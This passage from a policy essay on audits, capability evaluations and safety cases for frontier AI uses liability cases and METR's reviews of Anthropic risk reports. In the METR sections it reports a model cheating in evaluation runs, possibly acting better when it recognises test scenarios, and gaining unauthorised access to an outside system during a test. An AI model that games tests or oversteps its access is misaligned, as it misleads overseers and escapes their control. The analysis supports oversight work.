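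Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim with reasoning very close to Cardozo's. It found that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that extending the contract to cover people like her would expand the certifier's liability indefinitely.

The EU court disagreed about the purpose of the certifier's work, ruling that it was to protect the people who would use the implants. It found no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect products or read business records. But a certifier that has evidence of a possible breach must take all necessary steps to investigate. Each country's law determines whether patients can claim compensation if the certifier fails to do so.

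French courts have mostly sided with the patients. In 2018, the country's highest civil court overturned a ruling that had cleared the certifier, which had by then paid €5.7 million to women in the case (Medical Xpress (2018)). In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found the certifier liable and ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

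The most damaging evidence was in PIP's own records. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, explains that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. The certifier's auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

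TÜV Rheinland argued that matching gel to implants was complex and that it had to do so only if it already had signs of a problem. The court replied that the mismatch was itself an obvious sign and justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

The court upheld the finding that the certifier had failed in its duties, but it overturned much of the rest, and a court in Lyon had to reconsider the case. The Aix judges had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In a separate case in 2021, Paris judges had limited the certifier's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin). An assessor therefore may not have to pay for everything that happened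 while a certificate was in force.

Claimants also had to prove that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the judges rejected 6,205 claimants whose documents did not establish this. The rejection is now final for some of them, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. But the court did not change its view of the certifier's duties. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings under which a certifier can be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

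PIP's quality system looked sound on paper while its product was unsafe. Testing a few implants might have revealed this, but a better audit of the records would have too. Tarn's auditor could check records in a similar way. If Tarn claims that a safety filter checks every answer its model gives, she can compare the number of answers with the number the filter processed.

### The dam at Brumadinho

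Technical assessments can fail just as badly. On 25 January 2019, a dam that held waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Vale, the mine's owner, had hired engineers from the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD (a separate company from TÜV Rheinland), and they had declared the dam stable in 2018.

Unlike the certifier in the PIP case, these engineers assessed the structure itself. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows. This meant the dam was about 9% stronger than it needed to be to stay up. Specialists advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3, but the engineers accepted a lower minimum and signed the declaration. An expert panel later concluded that the dam had failed through liquefaction.

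The engineers had identified the right danger and measured it, so their main mistake may have been setting too low a standard for calling the dam stable. An AI evaluator could also measure a model's ability correctly but accept too high a limit. The engineers were also under commercial pressure. In an email that became public after the collapse, one of them wrote of expecting Vale to press TÜV SÜD on whether it would sign if the dam failed the analysis. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

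### Rules on independence

Independence rules are meant to reduce this kind of pressure before anything goes wrong. The table compares the rules in Article 37(3) of the DSA, the Illinois act and California's AB 1405, whose enacted text is on CalMatters.

| | DSA | Illinois | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other services | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit | No specific rule | No auditing of one's own work |
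| Financial interests | No conflicts of interest | None in either direction | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Later employment | No specific rule | No specific rule | No seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit |
| Fees tied to results | Banned | Banned | No express ban |
| Maximum length of service | Ten consecutive years | No limit | No limit |

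The Illinois rules have the largest gap on other services that an auditor sells to the company it audits. Suppose Tarn pays a firm $300,000 for the yearly audit and $3 million for help with writing its safety framework. The firm would have a strong reason to keep Tarn happy and would be judging its own advice. The DSA and AB 1405 would prohibit this arrangement. In Illinois, the firm might only have to describe the conflict in its report, unless a court decided that the consulting contract was a "financial interest" in Tarn.

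California weakened its rule on later employment. The mid-2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes this as a way to prevent collusion. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating with Tarn the day after she finishes, so she may already be thinking about a job there when she writes her report. But under a longer ban, some of the few people who understand frontier models might refuse audit work rather than give up a year of job offers. The law does restrict moves from the company to the audit firm, which can't have someone audit work they had significant responsibility for at the company in the previous 12 months.

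The lack of an explicit ban on result-based fees probably matters less, because a bonus for a clean opinion would almost certainly breach AB 1405's general rule on financial interests. California's other new law, SB 813, expressly bans such payments to designated verification organisations. But none of these laws stops an audited company from choosing and paying its auditor, so it can still replace one that criticises it, as X did.

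### What evaluators depend on

An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on the developer. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted computing credits and free access to models. If Tarn gave an evaluator $500,000 of credits a year, the evaluator might struggle to continue without them. Early access to models may be worth even more, because the evaluator can't buy it elsewhere.

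American laws on auditors mostly don't cover evaluators' arrangements with developers, because they apply to compliance audits. The GPAI Code requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but it also calls for developers to supply access, computing power and engineering help, so some dependence is unavoidable.

Contracts can also give the developer control over what the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review, and OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach to look at only one week of events. Developers may need to redact secrets, but a general right to veto publication is much harder to justify. A safer contract would let Tarn remove specified secrets within a fixed period, require it to describe what it removed, and guarantee access for the next evaluation whatever the result of this one.

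### Can a developer use an audit as a defence?

So far the defendant has been the assessor, but most victims would probably sue the developer, which has more money. Suppose an attacker uses Tarn's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues Tarn, which replies that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards.

According to the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court must therefore treat the audit as evidence that may support Tarn's claim to have been careful, but the hospital can argue that the auditor checked only the paperwork, or that Tarn changed its filter afterwards. Breaking one of those standards also does not by itself make a developer liable.

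Under the bill's early version, the hospital would have had to overcome the presumption of reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The final rule is better for victims and gives developers more reason to pay for a thorough audit, since a court is likely to give it more weight than a superficial one. But it offers developers less certainty, and some may decide a voluntary audit is not worth the cost. The audit report could also help the hospital, for example if it shows that Tarn knew about a weak filter and did not fix it.

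The sentence does not cover the auditor's own liability. If the audit was careless, the hospital would still have to show that the auditor owed it a duty.

### How much liability is enough?

An auditor who is never held liable for mistakes has less reason to look hard for problems. She may still worry about her reputation, but if her client prefers a clean report, a reputation for leniency could bring her more business. Professional discipline can also deter carelessness at established firms. According to Albert, the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence in work unrelated to X. Evaluators have no professional body with similar powers.

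AB 1405 holds auditors accountable mainly through the registry. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but only after written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. The first version of the bill expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final text has no such clause, although general fraud law still applies.

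Too much liability causes different problems. An AI auditor who fears being sued might avoid the most important duties, as Albert suspects some DSA auditors did, or fill her report with exclusions. Small evaluation groups might stop testing for catastrophic risks and leave the work to large firms that know less about models.

Liability beyond what an assessor can pay also has little effect. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and $10 million of insurance who owed $1 billion could pay only 1.5% of it. Raising the evaluator's liability from $15 million to $1 billion would add little reason to be careful and give victims no more money, but it might well lead the evaluator to leave the field.

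Cardozo's distinction between facts and opinions suggests a reasonable compromise. He considered auditors liable for deceit if they stated something false as a fact within their own knowledge, even if they believed it. An evaluator who reports 3,000 trials on the released version should answer for it if he ran 300, or tested an older version. He should also answer for careless work, such as ignoring a broken tool, though perhaps only up to a fixed limit on damages. That limit should not apply to fraud or recklessness. He should not have to pay if another team later finds an ability that no competent evaluator would have found at the time.

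### Protection for evaluators

Evaluators also need protection from the developers they test. A developer might close an evaluator's account, accuse them of breaking its terms of use, or sue them over a critical report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The GPAI Code's protection is narrower and bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow basic rules when testing a released model.

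The case for this protection is strong, because without it a developer can discourage tests that might embarrass it. The protection should still depend on responsible conduct, such as not exposing users' data and giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw. It should not shield evaluators from claims by injured people, who have no control over how carefully the evaluator works.

Illinois gives outside auditors little protection if they warn others about a danger. Its whistleblower rules cover certain employees of the developer, and the developer may impose confidentiality on the auditor. If Tarn refused to fix an urgent danger its auditor had found, she might have to choose between keeping quiet and risking a lawsuit. AB 1405 protects an auditing firm's employees when they report the firm's own violations, but doesn't similarly protect warnings about the client. Lawmakers could close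 this gap by letting assessors confidentially report an imminent danger to a named authority.

### Insurance

Insurance can make compensation more certain and spread the cost of mistakes. EU law required the certifier in the PIP case to carry liability insurance unless the state accepted the liability or did the inspections itself. But the EU court noted that this requirement did not by itself give patients a right to compensation. The AI Act has a similar insurance rule for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. The GPAI Code's requirements for external evaluators do not mention insurance, and neither do the audit provisions of the Illinois act, AB 1405 or SB 813.

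Requiring insurance would probably work for compliance audits, because insurers already cover accountants and could price the risk of a missed deadline or an unchecked log similarly. Catastrophic risk is far harder to price. If an evaluator has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion, the expected cost is $1 million a year, which could be more than the evaluator earns. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is only $10,000. Without past claims, insurers can't tell these cases apart, so they may refuse cover or exclude the disasters that worry the public most.

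A legislature could require assessors to insure themselves up to a fixed amount and make developers, who profit from the models, cover losses above it. Insurers would then know the most they could owe, and might offer lower premiums to assessors who keep good records and publish their methods. A developer might be unable to cover all the losses from the largest disasters, and the government would then have to decide whether to pay the rest.

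## Can a reviewed safety case combine audit and testing?

Even if the auditor carefully checks whether Tarn kept its promises and the evaluator carefully tests the model, neither has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Someone still has to draw that conclusion from the records and scores. In a safety case, the developer writes down the reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. An independent assessor can then look for mistakes in it.

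British regulations first required safety cases in 1984, from industrial sites where a major accident could happen. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries later adopted them, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. An organisation writes a safety case to demonstrate safety to itself first and to its regulator second.

### A worked case about biological weapons

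In a safety case, the developer breaks a top claim into sub-claims small enough to check. The developer supports each sub-claim with evidence, gives an argument for why the sub-claims together make the top claim true, and states the conditions under which the case holds.

Suppose Tarn's top claim is that its model, as released, gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. Tarn first has to define "serious help", for example as making a novice at least one and a half times as likely to succeed as with the internet alone. It would struggle to show by experiment that an unfiltered model falls below that threshold, because the results of the trial with 153 novices were compatible with both no help and serious help. Tarn therefore assumes that the unfiltered model could help, and argues that novices can't get that help.

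| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices can reach the model only through the public app, business customers' accounts or contractors' accounts | System maps and account lists | Records, and judgement about what the list leaves out |
| 2. The filter runs on all three routes | Settings, and counts of answers given and answers filtered | Records |
| 3. The filter blocks nearly all harmful answers, even under persistent attack | Results of red-teaming | A test |
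| 4. Thieves cannot copy the model | Access logs and attempted break-ins by hired testers | Records and a test |
| 5. The answers that get past the filter are too few and too vague to give serious help | Biologists' reading of those answers | Expert judgement |

The argument is that a novice must use one of the three routes or a stolen copy, that the filter covers all three routes, and that security prevents theft. The conditions might be that Tarn keeps the same model and filter, exempts no customer from filtering, and knows of no public method for defeating the filter. If Tarn later exempts a vaccine company, the case no longer covers that company's staff.

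The tests and the records depend on each other. Suppose red-teaming supports a limit of 0.1% on the share of harmful requests that get past the filter, but 1% of harmful requests arrive by a route where the filter is off. If the unfiltered model answers all of those, about 1.1% of harmful requests succeed overall. Running twice as many clean tests would halve the 0.1% limit but lower the total only to about 1.05%. Finding and closing the unfiltered route would lower it to 0.1%. The average also understates Tarn's risk, because an attacker who discovers the unfiltered route can send every request through it.

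The UK's AI Security Institute has published a template for a related safety case, in which a developer argues that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm by hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and uses the scores to support the main claim. Tarn could use the same structure, but a case that relies on safeguards needs many more records than one that relies on a lack of ability.

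### What an independent assessor does

The assessor of Tarn's case would first check that the evidence is real. They might repeat a sample of the attacks on the filter, as evaluators ordinarily do, and compare Tarn's count of filtered answers with the system logs, as an auditor would.

The assessor then has to decide whether each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. If Tarn's red team gave up after an hour, its failure is little evidence that persistent attackers would fail too. The sub-claims together also have to support the top claim. Tarn's five would not be enough if business customers could retrain the model in a way that weakened the filter.

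Omissions are harder to find, because nothing in the document points to them. The assessor could write their own list of routes to the model before reading Tarn's, and ask engineers which accounts have unusual settings. If the assessor finds a missing route, they have to work out whether it matters. An internal account probably matters if thousands of contractors use it, but probably not if three biologists use it under supervision.

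Finally, the assessor checks that the conditions are still true, and does so again after the release. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail. This fits a safety case well, since the developer has already written the assumptions down.

An audit opinion on Tarn would cover the filter's settings, and a test report would cover the attacks. The assessor uses both and judges whether they are enough. That question is more useful to answer, but two assessors with the same file are less likely to agree on it.

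### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

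Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The fire broke out after air-to-air refuelling. A suitable assessment would have identified the risks of changes to the aircraft, including the one that allowed it to refuel in the air, according to Human Factors 101.

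Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of them to clarify responsibilities or simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*). One was that a single Military Airworthiness Authority should regulate all three armed services. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* later tracked the authority's progress. The review also recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and written in-house, and that they be renamed "risk cases" so that the people writing them would not start by assuming safety. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said he had also recommended using PowerPoint less.

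The Nimrod safety case is a serious warning for AI because it had an independent adviser, which did not help when everyone expected the aircraft to be found safe. Frontier models have much shorter safety records than the Nimrod had, but their developers have a stronger commercial reason to expect the same finding.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic made three general claims about the models and examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR has reviewed this report and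 several later ones.

| Anthropic's case | Dates of METR's review | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, one formal staff interview | Risk low, some reasoning possibly overconfident |
| February 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible, several sub-claims weak |
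| February 2026: automated research | Published May 2026 | Additional private materials | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
| August 2026: automated research | Published November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold possibly crossed |

#### A check of records that changed the case

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately rates the information behind each claim, the quality of the reasoning, and METR's agreement with the claim. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such a penalty can make the reasoning misleading.

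Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model would probably not have shown this, because the evidence was in the training records.

The review also had gaps. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computation used in training. It also remained unconvinced that a model with dangerous motives would reveal them in its reasoning, though it considered such motives unlikely in Opus 4.

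#### Disagreements about Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two main objections to the case for Opus 4.6. The first is that the model could probably recognise the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's alignment tests and might behave better in them. METR's own time-horizon measurements gave it another reason for doubt. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not searched for cheating in the same way both times.

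The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence that the model was incapable of sabotage. Its main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them. An auditor who checked only the final count would have found it correct.

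METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list. Given the short time, Anthropic probably mostly changed the text, not the model or its safeguards. Developers need a chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but a review that covers only the final version could hide how weak the case was at first. METR avoided this by publishing reviews of both versions and recommending the review of the original.

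#### A good conclusion from a weak case

In a February 2026 report on a wider set of risks, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR still considers the conclusion inadequately supported.

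This is a good argument for letting assessors run tests, because a reviewer with only the documents would have had to either reject a conclusion that was probably right or accept it for bad reasons.

METR wrote, however, that it would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage by Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not have that evidence. The absence of known incidents also depends on how well people have searched for them. METR's reviewers could not have known in March that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test in January, because Anthropic only discovered this in August (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

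Anthropic found that incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside review can therefore expose an omission before the review begins.

The terms of the reviews have also changed. In February, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. By November, according to METR, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

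### The missing route

The gap in Tarn's filtering resembles one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor that supplied the contractors.

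Anthropic's February report rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons "very low" without considering these platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low". It used a model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

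An evaluator who attacked the public version of Claude would have found the filters on. An auditor who compared the number of answers with the number filtered could have found the unfiltered answers, but only if her total included the contractors' platforms. To find them, an assessor would have needed to ask who else could use the model.

METR's published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, but not biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request an external review, had not asked for one when the report came out.

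Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, compare the draft section on misalignment with internal messages, documents and code. The check took 24 minutes. The model listed faults including a repeatedly failing mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The result suggests how much an outside assessor could learn from the same access, although a check by the developer's own model is not external assurance. The METR staff who reviewed that section in October had only the internal report.

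### When is a case good enough?

The safety case format makes it easier to see what follows when a piece of evidence fails. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists limitations at the end. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning that leaves no visible trace. The report acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of the later claims fail too. Someone reading separate audit and test reports might treat them as independent evidence and miss an assumption they share.

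The developer still chooses the claims and the evidence, and an assessor given a well-organised document may check only what is in it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic lists eight routes to disaster and treats the danger as small once it has dealt with each. He thinks this would be convincing only if Anthropic had prepared its defences without those eight routes in mind. Anthropic's defenders could reply that any risk assessment must start with a list, and that METR accepted this one in the earlier reports. Asking the assessor to write a separate list first, as in Tarn's case, would at least test whether an outsider thinks of the same dangers.

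METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk in all four reviews in the table. This could be because the models posed little risk or because METR was too easily persuaded. METR's criticism of the February report on automated research is evidence against the second explanation, because METR rejected the company's argument even though it agreed with the conclusion. A stronger test would be to give assessors some cases with planted errors and omissions and count how many they find.

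Assessors also lack settled criteria for accepting a case. METR agreed with the overall conclusion for Opus 4.6 even though it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. That may have been sensible, since the other claims and the public record also counted. But no rule determines how many doubtful claims a case can contain, so another competent assessor might have rejected it. An opinion on the whole case would therefore not meet the suitable-criteria standard that auditors must apply.

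Even people with full access disagree about the final judgment. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior staff had argued on both sides, according to the review by Claude that The Next Web describes. Some of the best evidence in METR's assessment of research at Anthropic was also hard to interpret. Much of the redacted material had several plausible explanations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain.

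Developers could reduce this problem by stating in advance what would defeat the case. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion. Tarn could commit to withdrawing its top claim if a red team gets a complete set of harmful instructions within 40 hours, or if any route open to contractors lacks the filter. Two assessors could then agree on whether the case had failed, even if they disagreed about the 40-hour limit. As with Tarn's biology threshold, someone outside the company would have to set or approve that limit.

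Developers that sign the GPAI Code already have to explain in their model reports why they consider the risks acceptable, so they could turn those reports into safety cases. The review would take the most time. METR's first review took almost ten weeks, and even the three-week review in 2026 examined only sabotage. To allow quick releases, an assessor could review the whole argument once and then check only the sub-claims that a new model or filter has changed.

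A reviewed safety case can combine auditing and testing if the assessor can examine the records, run tests and look for dangers the developer didn't list. If the assessor can only read the case, the review mainly assesses the quality of the argument. The assessor should publish separate findings on the sub-claims, so that a regulator can rely on a firm result about, for example, a filter's coverage without accepting a much less certain judgement that the model is safe.

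## Does oversight of frontier models need both forms?

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control for companies that train frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as controls on the model, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. Because the third layer can be either an auditor or an evaluator, Tarn could keep the promise by hiring only an accounting firm or only a red team. That would be enough only if the one it hired could also do the other's work.

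### The case for each answer

The case for starting with audits is that a regulator can enforce a duty now. If Tarn promised a test and skipped it, an auditor can prove this from dates, and a court can fine Tarn without deciding how dangerous the model was. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews both to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure outsiders. Gomez and colleagues found that audits of a company's systems and governance give "broader and more durable coverage" than tests of its models. They were writing about internal audits, but the finding probably applies to external ones too.

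Those who would start with evaluation reply that a developer can follow the rules and still be unsafe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria to answer the question "what do the Frameworks actually commit each company to do?" If a framework commits a company to little, a clean audit opinion gives little assurance of safety. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers should publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which goes beyond the disclosure that California and New York require. Evaluation also has the stronger record so far, as tests have found most of the known hazards in models' behaviour.

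The argument for requiring both is that an outsider can be right about what they examined but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company with a well-controlled flagship product and a riskier system that nobody examined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that evaluators understand models and attacks, that assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and that "both perspectives are necessary". Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in this view. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), who has no such product to sell, also says that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

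Others would mandate neither yet. The best evidence for waiting comes from CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), though it does not oppose outside assessment. It says that building evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure is still "notoriously difficult", and that experts hardly agree on which risks matter most. A mandate could therefore write weak tests into law. When President Trump signed the accord, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

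For the most capable models, requiring both capability evaluations and compliance audits seems right because each depends on the other. Many duties in a safety framework apply only if a test score passes a threshold, so an auditor needs a trustworthy score to tell which duties applied. An evaluator who sees only the model needs an audit to confirm that the company released the version tested. The methods are still immature, but that is a poor reason to skip either the evaluations or an audit of precise commitments.

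### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed design for combining compliance audits with capability evaluations. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an outside auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | What it covers | Access and time | What the reader still has to assume |
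|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface, with filters on and off; a few documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some of the model's internals, logs, decision records, unredacted safety cases, interviews across departments; months at least | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
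| AAL-3, high | All of the company's activities | Full access to every model, and authority to examine anything; several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, including the computing hardware | Tamper-evident logs, tests of chips, unannounced inspections by separate teams; continuous | Nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers failed to foresee |

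The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for each level show how the two forms merge. At AAL-1, the assessor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is an evaluator's finding. At AAL-2, the assessor reports having reproduced the company's own tests, which an evaluator could do, and having confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, which an auditor could do.

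AAL-1 was about the highest level outsiders had reached when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

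The scale works poorly as a label because it assumes that access to models and access to records increase together, which often won't happen. A team might spend months studying a model's internals and never see a committee's minutes. Labelling that work "AAL-1" would understate the testing, while "AAL-2" would suggest that someone had checked the company. A report should therefore state separate levels for the model and the organisation.

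### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose are narrower, covering only a company's adherence to its own safety framework. The company and the reviewer have to settle six questions: who does the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect decisions, and when the review takes place. The proposal offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each question, and a company can choose different levels for different questions.

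The last two questions matter most for combining the review with testing. If Tarn's reviewer visits every January and reports in March, her findings can improve next year's releases but cannot stop a bad release. If she reports before each major release, Tarn can still act on her findings, but she has less time to look. Homewood and colleagues also list three drawbacks: more people with access to secrets, extra expense, and damage to a company's reputation if the findings are bad. The first two are real drawbacks. The third is partly intended, because a review that could never embarrass Tarn would give it little reason to behave better.

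An independent body could score each framework itself when the company publishes it, using criteria like those Stelling and colleagues adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The reviewer could print that score beside her opinion. Readers would then see if Tarn had fully complied with a weak set of promises.

### A complement to internal work, and CDT's conditions

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, since a company's staff know their systems best. It suggests matching the outside assessment to the risk. Outside assessors might only confirm the company's results for a model far from any capability threshold, but might also test the model with their own methods if it is near or above one.

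This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it relies on the developer's own test to determine how close the model is to the threshold. Suppose Tarn's staff do a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities and report a score of 30 when a better team would get 58. The model then gets the light check intended for harmless models, and the outsider may never run the test that would reveal the mistake. Tarn could avoid this by letting the outsider pick a few models at random for the full check.

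CDT starts from the public's interests rather than the developer's. In September 2026 it supported outside assessment on the condition that assessors examine the most consequential ways AI creates risk and the harms that most affect people. CDT's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), says outsiders should be able to investigate "without constraint on the scope of inquiry" and describe their findings as they see fit.

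By that standard, most current arrangements fall short, because the developer usually agrees the scope in advance. But an auditor needs criteria, so an unlimited scope would be hard to audit against. Both demands can be met if the auditor works from a fixed list of duties and the evaluator has a share of the time, say a quarter, to pursue anything that looks worrying.

### Evaluators inside the company

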